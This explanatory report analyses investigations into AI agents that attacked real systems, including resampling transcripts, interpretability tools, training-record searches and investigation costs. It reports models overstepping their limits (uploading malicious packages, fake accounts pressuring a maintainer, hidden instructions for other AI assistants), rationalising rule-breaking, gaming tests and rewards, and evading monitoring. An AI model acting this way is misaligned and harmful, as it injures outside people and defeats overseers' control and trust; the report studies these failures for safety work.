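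Checks that need less computation require more trust or more access. *TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, records small fingerprints of a model's activations as it generates text. Someone else with the same weights can later recompute and compare them using a fraction of the original computation. In tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm, and it worked across different types of chip. Alternatively, secure hardware can sign a certificate of exactly which code is running. Auditors can review these certificates later if someone keeps them, as Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*.

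All three methods need preparation before an incident. A company that commits to its weights only afterwards can prove which model it is running now, but not that the same model carried out the attack.

### Restarting Mythos 5 partway through

Anthropic had the transcript and the model, so it could use resampling, which means restarting the model from a chosen point in the transcript. The method has four steps:

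1. Cut the transcript shortly before the action of interest.
2. Make one or more edited versions, for example by adding evidence that a website is real, and keep an unedited one for comparison.
3. Have the model continue from each version many times.
4. Count how often it takes the harmful action in each case. Anthropic used another language model to do the counting.

Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from action 58, when the model was exploring its surroundings and had not yet done anything harmful, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to uploading the malicious package. The researchers edited the latest tool results, or inserted new ones, to make details such as security certificates look more clearly real or more clearly fake. They then let the model continue for five turns.

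The edits greatly changed what Mythos 5 wrote but had little effect on what it did. In runs restarted from action 67, the share in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It acted outside its test environment in about 45% of these runs, whether the evidence was edited to look real, edited to look fake or left unedited. In runs restarted from action 58, that rate stayed between roughly 74% and 89%. In one run, the model wrote that it might be looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

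The researchers then added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. After that, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

Anthropic suspected that the model was continuing partly because it had already started. To test this, Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the message, the model never stopped. When the message was the last thing the model read, it stopped immediately in 90% of runs. That fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the message, and to 40% when three turns did.

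This result casts doubt on a fix Anthropic suggested in July, when it thought Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. The prompt comes at the start of a run, hundreds of actions before the trouble. A clearer prompt might still keep the model from starting down the wrong path, which the experiment didn't test. But OpenAI's agents had clear limits in their instructions and attacked Hugging Face anyway.

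#### Different models needed different fixes

The same method gave different answers for the other two models. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was a real company. In unedited re-runs it acted against the target about 69% of the time, and adding a registration record for a years-old business left the rate at 67%. A banner saying access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read material. A message from the user prohibiting access cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have assumed it had permission, so clearer evidence that the company was real made little difference.

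Anthropic restarted the internal research model with instructions that it could end the task, without penalty, if a fault in the environment had made success impossible. The model gave up within four turns in every run that started from the point where it discovered that its target was gone. When Anthropic restarted it from a later point, where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of runs.

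These experiments begin to answer one of METR's harder questions, whether a proposed remedy would work. They also show that treating the incidents as one problem just because they all came from the same misconfigured exercises would be misleading.

### How re-running overturned the July explanation

Anthropic based its July account mainly on the models' written reasoning. Claude had repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, and Anthropic took this to mean that Claude believed it, "arguably reasonably", and had attacked real systems by mistake. Anthropic was also reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

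The September assessment used the same transcripts, but the re-runs contradicted both points. Stronger evidence that the systems were real had barely changed what Mythos 5 did, although the model could recognise such evidence. Anthropic showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had contained a clear statement to that effect for only about 1% of its actions.

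The research model's decision to stop was unusual too. In re-runs from the point where it had recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a roughly even chance of stopping within 120 actions and a 94% chance within 500. But if its decisions depended heavily on one another, as Anthropic thinks possible, it could have continued indefinitely.

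Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. This explanation fits the evidence better, although it doesn't show that Mythos 5 knew the target was real. The 88% figure counts runs in which the model said the target *might* be real, and it could have said that while still thinking a simulation much more likely. Carrying on would then have been reckless, but its statements about the simulation could have been sincere. This also explains why an unambiguous statement stopped the original plan. Tests of the model's internal activity gave only weak signs of unexpressed doubts.

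A company can report within days what a model did and what reasons appeared in its output, but it should not present those reasons as the cause until it has re-run the incident under changed circumstances and observed how the model behaves.

### Rebuilding the exercise from the start

Resampling from partway through a transcript is biased, because the restarted model is given everything up to that point, including its own earlier misconduct, and may continue in the same way. To measure how often a model starts misbehaving, investigators have to rerun the whole exercise from the beginning.

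Anthropic built three simulated scenarios for this. The first was a capture-the-flag exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the stated limits. The second gave the model ordinary software tasks that it couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The third was a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, including a message board where other agents had left instructions. Anthropic made the exploits in this version easy because it wanted to measure willingness rather than skill.

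| Scenario and behaviour | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag: at least one severely harmful action | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Software tasks: tried to leave the sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Simplified Hugging Face attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row comes from 150 runs per model. Severe harm included faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting a malicious package and breaking into an outsider's system. The margin of error is about six percentage points for Mythos 5 and between seven and eight for the other two. Mythos 5 clearly did worse than its successors in this test, but the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could easily be chance.

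The percentages are much weaker evidence of how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use. An automated auditor ran the scenarios and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Anthropic also does not know how often users give its models impossible tasks with unclear limits.

A more basic problem is that the replica was a simulation. In every run where Mythos 5 caused severe harm, it had said that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of those runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people or companies it met as bots or actors. The newer models also caused severe harm only when they said they were in a simulation. Because they were right, their behaviour is less worrying than it would be on the real internet. A more realistic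 replica would reduce this problem, but no safe replica can eliminate it.

The results also vary by scenario. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to leave its sandbox, but on its own chart the older Sonnet 4.6 tried to do so more often, in 70% of runs. No released model attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. The scenario could therefore produce an attack, but these results are weak evidence of how OpenAI's own model would behave in it.

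### How many runs are enough

A re-run that goes well may mean that the model is safe in that situation, or that nobody tried often enough. If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of seeing it, investigators need:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| True rate of the behaviour | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
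|---|---|
| 5.5% | 53 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.025% | 11,982 |

The last rate comes from Anthropic's estimate that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, or one in 4,000, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying it was in a simulation. A test of 150 runs would have less than a 4% chance of catching behaviour that rare, but at the same rate it would occur about 250 times in a million runs.

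Failing to reproduce a behaviour is weak evidence that it never happens, as is failing to find it in old transcripts. If a behaviour never appears in 150 runs, its true rate could still be nearly 2%. The published percentages for Opus 4.7 are consistent with 48 runs for each version of the transcript. If that is right, the user's message that "stopped" the attack could still fail up to 6% of the time. With so few runs, a change of nearly 20 percentage points from the registration record could also go undetected, though the much larger effect of the banner would not.

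Full re-runs are slow, since repeating a 10-hour exercise 12,000 times would take 120,000 hours of total running time, even if many copies ran at once. Resampling is much faster because it starts near the action of interest. But thousands of continuations from action 67 show only what Mythos 5 does at that point in one transcript. To learn how it behaves more generally, investigators should spread the runs across many starting points and tasks.

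When a behaviour is very rare, false alarms can matter more than the number of runs. If the true rate is 0.025%, and the model that grades the runs catches every real case but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, four out of five flagged runs will be false alarms. The measured rate also depends on how the behaviour is defined. At action 67, Mythos 5 acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs in one of Anthropic's experiments and proceeded about 77% of the time in another, presumably because the two counted different things. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between versions of a transcript than in any single percentage, because the same grading errors are likely to affect both versions.

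## Explaining the behaviour from inside the model and its training

Re-running the incident showed which changes would have stopped Mythos 5, but not where its tendency to carry on came from. The simplest way to look for an explanation is to ask the model. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. About 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible real-world effect shortly after it committed to uploading the malicious package, but almost none did when it published the package about 1,300 actions later.

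The answers also changed for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Acknowledgement rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its plans only 7% of the time. Two contradictory answers can't both be honest reports of what the model believed, and more questions won't establish which one was.

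Interpretability tools examine a model's internal activity instead of its output. If Mythos 5 internally represented a target as real while writing that the target was simulated, such a tool might reveal the mismatch.

### Turning activations into words

Activations, the numbers inside the network, mean nothing to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder, an established tool, breaks each activation down into a few recurring patterns called features, which researchers can often label. But it does this for every token, so even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature readings, many of them about grammar or word choice, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). *Circuits Updates* also tests averaging the activations over a whole turn before breaking them down. A judging model chose the averaged features as the better description of the turn 77% of the time, but they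 were worse for picking out one turn from ten (74% accuracy against 95%). These are early results from a small open model.

Anthropic's main tool in the Mythos 5 investigation was the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which produces a paragraph of ordinary text for each activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how it works, using three copies of the same model:

1. The target model, which stays unchanged, supplies an activation.
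2. A second copy, the verbaliser, turns the activation into text.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone.

Training rewards the second and third copies when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. A description that leaves out something important makes the match worse, so the descriptions should become more informative.

The descriptions that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) gives of a model's activations don't necessarily become more truthful with training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) acknowledges that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. One NLA described a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Researchers can catch that kind of error by checking the transcript, but they have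 no such record of the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

To test whether NLAs help in an investigation, Anthropic used a small model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. AI auditors with NLAs identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the training data, while auditors with other interpretability tools did so in less than 3%. This is a large improvement, but auditors with NLAs still failed in at least 85% of attempts, even though the researchers had planted a single answer.

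The second tool, the template lens or T-lens, is simpler. Researchers average the activations that come just before a particular word in a large body of text to get a template for that word. They then measure how closely an activation from the incident resembles the template. The result is a score for a single word, such as "perhaps", without any context.

### Weak signs of unstated doubt

Anthropic applied both tools to passages where Mythos 5 had written that its environment was simulated. With the T-lens, words of uncertainty scored high at 11.6% of token positions in those sentences, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model's reasoning had called the environment simulated, the NLA descriptions contained a signal that it was real. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real one.

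Anthropic called these results inconclusive on their own and weakly suggestive that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. Anthropic knew that NLAs can invent things and that single-word scores are hard to interpret. The difference on the T-lens was also only 3.4 percentage points, and uncertainty in a sentence about a simulation may be about something else. The payment page was real, so the NLA's output may have described what the page looked like rather than a belief the model held about it. It would be useful to run the NLA on simulated exercises and count how often its output describes them as real, but Anthropic gives no such figure for the 44 actions.

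The researchers also looked for signs of rationalisation in the model's answers to questions. They counted a signal as stable if it appeared in at least three of five NLA readings over at least ten tokens. Of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless, 103 (4%) met that standard. Some of the readings contained the phrase "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this might just be an accurate summary of the text, because the model was writing an argument for continuing.

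Anthropic asked the internal research model whether it would proceed if it knew that its target was real. The model said no in 225 answers but continued the task anyway in 210 of them, and 10 of those 210 contained a stable signal of rationalisation. The researchers found no such signal in a comparison group of answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If the comparison group was the remaining 15 answers, this is weak evidence of a difference. At a rate of 10 in 210, the chance of finding no signals in 15 answers is (1 − 10/210)¹⁵, or about 48%.

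Expense also limits these tools. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens each, describing one activation for every token of a five-million-token transcript would take 1.5 billion tokens. Investigators therefore have to choose which moments to examine, and they should choose before seeing the results. Otherwise they may quote only the few readings that fit their theory.

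Although these methods are more independent, Anthropic's researchers say that in practice they trust written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because they have more experience interpreting them. That preference is reasonable given how immature the other methods are, but it leaves investigators relying mainly on the kind of evidence that misled the company in July.

### A growing demand for better tools

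Relying on models' written reasoning will become riskier if they do more of their work without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

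The team used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey cites the summer's incidents and says there is a growing need for forensic investigation, root-cause analysis and clear public explanations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had similarly turned towards practical problems a year earlier, as Nanda, Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

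Nobody seems to have used such tools on the Hugging Face attack. Henry (2026) notes in the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear in neither METR's report nor OpenAI's. METR couldn't have examined the main model because OpenAI had locked it away. Even with access, METR might have learned little. Henry quotes the Google DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques struggle with large models, agents and long chains of thought, and the attack involved all three.

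### Investigating without looking inside

In July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people during a hacking test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI investigated the model without interpretability tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted a malicious change to an open-source project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. It referred to the people it targeted as "personas".

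In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used the summaries that long-running agents write when their history grows too long. They took the summary from just before the attack, removed wording that misleadingly described people as simulated, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue, with another model simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

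After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs. They counted preparing an attack as continuing. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

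Anthropic, by contrast, had stopped the package upload by adding a single line stating that a host was real. Placement may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result, while AISI put its additions in a summary of earlier work. Anthropic's re-runs showed that a reminder loses much of its effect within a few turns.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real and catalogued 15 types of plainly invalid argument in the answers. The most common, in about 90% of answers, was that the project must be a planted target because it contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human programmers who use Claude routinely write such files. Another, in about a third of answers, was that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise.

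All of these invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had just been bad at weighing evidence, some of its mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion. Less capable Claude models also made fewer of these mistakes, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern. This is better evidence of biased reasoning than anything the NLAs produced, although it depends on another Claude model, Opus 5, to classify the answers.

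The same approach can also reveal a benign explanation for suspicious behaviour. In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an experiment in which models appeared to resist shutdown. Their tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro was trying to finish its task under ambiguous instructions. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. In the AISI case, clarification mostly changed Mythos 5's answers, and only an explicit prohibition changed its behaviour much.

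AISI could not say what had produced the bias. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they lacked the training information to test this. They also could not tell whether Anthropic had since fixed the problem. In 100 new simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But the newer Claude models may have behaved better only because they were much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. That possibility came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs.

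### Searching the training record

Anthropic could look at the training itself. It began by measuring biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, running each model five times per scenario. A grading model scored the results from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The older Claude models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9, Mythos Preview 2.4, Mythos 5 about 4, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 below 2. Newer models generally did better, but Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview, which came before it, so differences between those two models' training are a good place to look for a cause.

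Anthropic then ran classifiers, which were language models with instructions to flag a particular behaviour, over episodes from reinforcement learning. They flagged cases where a model recognised a rule, argued its way around it and then broke it. In 42% of the flagged Mythos 5 episodes, the model's argument was that the tests wouldn't check. Others involved inventing an excuse to give up or guessing what the answer key contained. The rates at different stages of training were:

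| Stage of training | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Middle | 2.5% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Late | 2.6% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

If training had consistently rewarded this behaviour, the rates measured by the classifier should have risen. None did, so Anthropic concluded that its training environments did not directly encourage it. But Mythos 5 finished with a lower rate than Mythos 5.1, even though Mythos 5.1 behaved far better in the simulated scenarios, so the classifier was probably measuring something only loosely related to what went wrong in the incident. Anthropic acknowledges that the connection is unclear.

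An average can also hide a problem in a small group of tasks. If breaking a rule lowers the score in most environments but raises it in a few badly designed ones, the overall rate of rule-breaking will fall while the model learns to break rules in situations like those few. A more direct test would run the same task many times and compare the scores of attempts with and without the behaviour. Anthropic doesn't report doing this.

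A second search was for behaviour closer to the incident, in which the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts by saying it was in a simulation. Most examples came from tasks in which a model operates a website or program through its screen. Some of these tasks were faulty and had no solution, and models responded by making up data, guessing passwords or resetting other people's accounts. In one episode, Mythos 5 paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, on the grounds that it was in a sandbox.

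Within these groups of tasks, the rate for Mythos 5 fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late. Mythos 5.1's late rate was 0.022%, which fits the theory that Mythos 5 learned the excuse on these tasks. Opus 5 doesn't fit the theory, because its rate of 0.21% was higher than Mythos 5's late rate, yet it showed little biased reasoning afterwards. Anthropic also suggests that models may lean towards assuming a simulation when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in one. This is plausible, but testing it would require training a model on a different mix.

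Classifiers that search a model's chain of thought will also find less misbehaviour than occurred if the model has learned to conceal its reasoning. Rewarding or penalising the chain of thought could teach a model to leave out whatever the grader dislikes, so Anthropic tries to avoid training on it. However, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs.

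### Two versions from one checkpoint

A fork experiment starts from a single checkpoint and trains two or more copies differently. Everything before the fork is the same, so investigators can attribute any later difference to the change in training or to chance. The method is similar to resampling a transcript, but applied to training.

Anthropic had a promising candidate for such a test, because it had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on a few environments designed to teach the model appropriate limits, for instance by setting an impossible task and rewarding the model only for accepting that it had failed. Anthropic left these environments out of the second version's training, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs.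 Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

Anthropic later compared the final Mythos 5 with a model trained on a broader set of these alignment environments. Both came from the same checkpoint, midway through reinforcement learning:

| Model | Average biased-reasoning score | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 5.2 | 6 |
| Branch with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |
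| Final Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |

The score improved in both branches, but more in the one with the extra environments. Anthropic now regards leaving those environments out as a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned. Anthropic found no single root cause and still doesn't fully understand why the bias was so severe in this model.

This evidence supports little more than the conclusion that dropping the environments probably contributed. Anthropic doesn't say whether the better branch was the original first version or a newer model trained on environments it developed later. If it was the first version, the second version's new penalty for asking unnecessary questions could also be partly responsible, since a model that has learned not to ask may be less likely to check whether a target is in scope. If the branch was newer, it shows that a better set of environments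 would have helped, but not how much difference the few that Anthropic dropped would have made.

The comparison also seems to involve only one training run on each side. Running more test scenarios makes each model's score more precise, but doesn't show how much the score would vary if Anthropic repeated the training with different random choices. If the environments made no difference, a side chosen in advance would still have a 1 in 2 chance of scoring better with one run per side. With three runs per side, the chance that all three of its runs would score better than all three on the other side is 1 in 20.

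### Adding and removing suspect data

Investigators can also test a suspected cause by adding more of it. Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the trained model attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. It had not behaved as badly before this training, which shows that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of misconduct.

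This doesn't show that cheating produced the behaviour in Mythos 5. Courts make the same distinction in toxic-substance cases, where a claimant must show both that a chemical can cause a disease and that it caused this patient's. The dose also matters, because a model trained on 80 flawed environments gets far more concentrated exposure than one trained on them among a much larger number of sound ones. When Anthropic reviewed its production environments in spring 2026, it flagged over 10% for problems of some kind, so some exposure was likely.

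Removing the suspected cause and training again, which researchers call an ablation, would be more convincing. Anthropic came close in February 2026, when it noticed that Mythos Preview had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. It went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the environments and resumed training. This was a repair, not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic has not published rates of the behaviour from before and after. But it shows that a developer can retrain quickly if it catches a problem within days and still has the checkpoint.

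To test whether the suspect tasks caused the behaviour in Mythos 5, Anthropic would have to go back to a point in training before those tasks, remove them, and repeat the rest of the training. It has reported no such experiment. The expense is an obvious deterrent. A developer also gains less from proving which environment was at fault if it has already fixed or removed them, as Anthropic has in many of these cases.

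### Tracing behaviour to individual examples

Retraining without each suspect in turn is hopeless when there are millions of them. Training-data attribution methods try to estimate what would happen without actually doing it. The best-known are influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted for modern machine learning in 2017. If a model has parameters θ and learned from *n* examples, the estimated effect of removing example *z* on some output *f* is:

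Δ*f* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*f*(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*, θ)

The last term is the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the final model, and so how far the parameters would move without that push. The first gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each parameter.

To see how the estimate works, suppose a model's only parameter is the average of ten numbers, nine zeros and a 100. The average is 10. With a squared-error loss (half the squared difference), the Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the 100 is 10 − 100 = −90. The formula divides this by the ten data points and so estimates, without any retraining, that removing the 100 would change the average by −9. The true change is −10.

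The Hessian is the main obstacle for large models. For a model with a trillion parameters, it has 10²⁴ entries, too many to store, so researchers approximate it. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, applied influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters, although they searched only part of the training data. They found that the most influential passages tended to share words with the output in small models and themes in larger ones.

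In 2024 Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google searched the entire 160-billion-token training set of an 8-billion-parameter model for the passages that most affected it. Meta trained its Llama 3 models that year on more than 15 trillion tokens, roughly a hundred times as many. Ordinary keyword search was better than Chang's method at finding passages that stated a given fact, but worse at finding the ones that most affected the model. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a simpler tool that searches trillions of training tokens in seconds for exact matches with a model's output. A match shows that the model could have been trained on a phrase, but not that the phrase changed its behaviour.

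Reinforcement learning is harder still, because the model generates its own training data. If investigators remove one environment from the first week, the model will act differently in the second week and produce different episodes to learn from. Influence functions normally assume that the other examples stay the same. Anthropic doesn't mention influence functions in its account of its Mythos 5 search. For now, their most realistic use in an investigation is to narrow down the possible causes to test in a retraining experiment.

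An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic reports that NLAs similarly helped its researchers find the training data responsible. That fault was distinctive and had a specific source, whereas biased reasoning has many forms, and the examples that encourage it may have little in common on the surface.

### What each method can prove

A claim about cause implies a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Methods that only observe a model or its training can suggest such a claim, but an experiment has to test it:

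| Method | What a clear result supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning and follow-up questions | A hypothesis | Whether the model's account is accurate |
| NLAs and the T-lens | A hypothesis, or some support for one | Whether the reading is invented or merely describes the text |
| Classifiers over training episodes | That the behaviour occurred in training | Whether training rewarded it and it carried over |
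| Data attribution | A ranked list of suspects | Whether removing them changes the behaviour |
| Training on suspect environments | That they can cause the behaviour | Whether they did so in this model |
| A fork with one difference | That the difference probably mattered | How much is due to chance |
| Repeated retraining without the suspect data | That the data made a difference in this model | What else contributed |

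The proof needed depends on the decision. A developer should fix a training environment that rewards cheating as soon as it finds one, whether or not that environment caused an incident. A public statement that a cause has been found and removed needs much stronger evidence, because customers and regulators may rely on it when deciding whether to allow the model back into use. An investigator should say which of these methods a conclusion is based on and how many training runs support it.

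Even perfect experiments might not find a single root cause. Suppose two groups of training environments each teach a model the same bad habit. Removing only one group changes nothing, because the other is enough to teach the habit, so an investigator who tests them separately will wrongly rule out both. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because ten groups have 1,024 possible combinations. Mechanical faults can also have redundant causes, but an engineer can usually inspect the broken part, whereas the effects of one training environment are mixed with those of all the others across the model's weights.

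"No single root cause" can therefore be an accurate finding, but it can also be convenient for a company that has stopped looking, and outsiders cannot tell which is the case without knowing which experiments the company ran. Investigators of trained systems would do better to ask which changes the developer could have made to prevent the behaviour, and how much each would have reduced it. Some of the answers will be human decisions, such as the choice to release the second version of Mythos 5 when its slightly worse test score could have been ordinary variation. That choice is easier to learn from than any one episode in the training data.

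Anthropic reports that the extra alignment environments lowered the average score across its 12 scenarios from 4.1 to 2.8, while Mythos 5.1 scored about 1.6. If the scores are comparable, those environments account for around half of the difference between the two models. The rest must come from other changes Anthropic made to Mythos 5.1's training, and nobody outside the company can test which ones mattered.

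## Adding up the cost

Anthropic could test some of those changes by retraining the model without them, but retraining is by far the most expensive step in an investigation. As rough estimates, finding out what a group of agents did might cost around a million dollars, and proving which part of their training led them to do it could cost more than twenty times as much. The assumptions behind these estimates matter more than the totals.

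| Part of the bill | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Preservation before any incident | A fixed cost to build the logging system, then the volume of data |
| Staff time | A fixed minimum, then the depth of explanation |
| AI analysis of logs | The volume of data and the number of questions |
| Re-running the model | Depth: the number of possible causes, and how rare the behaviour is |
| Retraining experiments | Depth: the number of suspects, and of repeat runs for each |
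| Legal review and redaction | A fixed minimum, then depth, since a fuller explanation reveals more about training |
| Delay to other work | How long the inquiry ties up staff, chips and models |

Preservation is the only cost a developer pays even if nothing goes wrong. Storage is a small share of that cost unless the developer keeps many full checkpoints.

Review and redaction take longer than one might expect from the table. METR spent six days on site at OpenAI, but four weeks passed between its arrival and publication. In that time it sent OpenAI six versions of its report and received four rounds of comments and redactions. METR also added some details after leaving, when it could no longer check them against the data. In one case it had to piece together two halves of an agent's message from context.

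Limiting the data for an analysis can also create more work. OpenAI first provided a narrow selection of transcripts, then a broader set, and METR had to redo most of its analysis.

### What METR's inquiry cost

METR estimates that its three investigators used about $400,000 in free computing credits over their six days on site, or roughly $22,000 per person per day. They spent most of the credits on GPT-5.6 Sol, which then cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to the OpenAI developer forum post *Sol now costs over 20% less*.

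If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens, reading all of them once took 6.5 billion tokens and cost about $32,500. METR's twelve sweeps would then come to $390,000. This is close to METR's total, but partly by luck, because METR also paid for follow-up analysis and probably got a discount on text the model had recently read. Still, repeated reading was probably a large part of the bill. One person would need a little over 160 years to read the transcripts once, which would cost about $85 million at $520,000 a year.

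METR also needed permission to spend the credits quickly. At OpenAI's initial limit of 40 million tokens a minute, twelve sweeps would have taken more than 32 hours. OpenAI raised the limit to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. The final limit cut the time for twelve sweeps to just over three hours and let METR use up to $2,000 worth of input tokens a minute.

The same work would already be much cheaper. On 21 August, five days after METR's last day on site, OpenAI lowered Sol's input price by 20% and its output price by a third, as reported in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, shows the newer GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 for input, $10 for output and $0.10 for repeated input, which used to cost $0.50. Each of these prices is 60% to 80% lower than METR's, so the same number of tokens would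 now cost between $80,000 and $160,000, whatever the mix of token types.

The $400,000 doesn't include wages, such as those of the OpenAI researchers who extracted data and repeated some of METR's checks during a busy period. Companies and evaluators could make future inquiries easier to budget for by publishing the hours they worked as well as the computing they used.

### What staged scanning saves

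The cost of having a model read a set of transcripts is:

cost = transcripts × tokens per transcript × price per token × number of sweeps

Anthropic reports how many transcripts it searched for unreported incidents, but not what the search cost. If each transcript contained 50,000 tokens and reading cost $1 per million tokens, reading the 9.2 million transcripts that passed the first stage would cost about $460,000, and reading all 481 million would cost about $24 million. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $1 as the current discounted rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model, when the customer can wait for results.

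The first stage was a search for web and network addresses, which ordinary software can do for almost nothing. At 200 KB each, the transcripts would come to 96 TB. A program that searched 100 MB a second would finish in about 270 hours, and at the $0.05 an hour that Anthropic charges for container time, this would cost about $13. (The storage estimate earlier assumed transcripts half this size, which would halve all of these figures.)

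The choice of model matters as much as the staging:

| Price per million input tokens | Reading 9.2 million transcripts | Reading 481 million transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 (GPT-6 Luna, discounted) | $23,000 | $1.2 million |
| $1 (Claude Sonnet 5.5, discounted) | $460,000 | $24 million |
| $5 (Claude Fable 5.1, discounted) | $2.3 million | $120 million |

The models' written verdicts would add a little. At 500 tokens per transcript, Sonnet 5.5's would add $23,000 to the smaller job.

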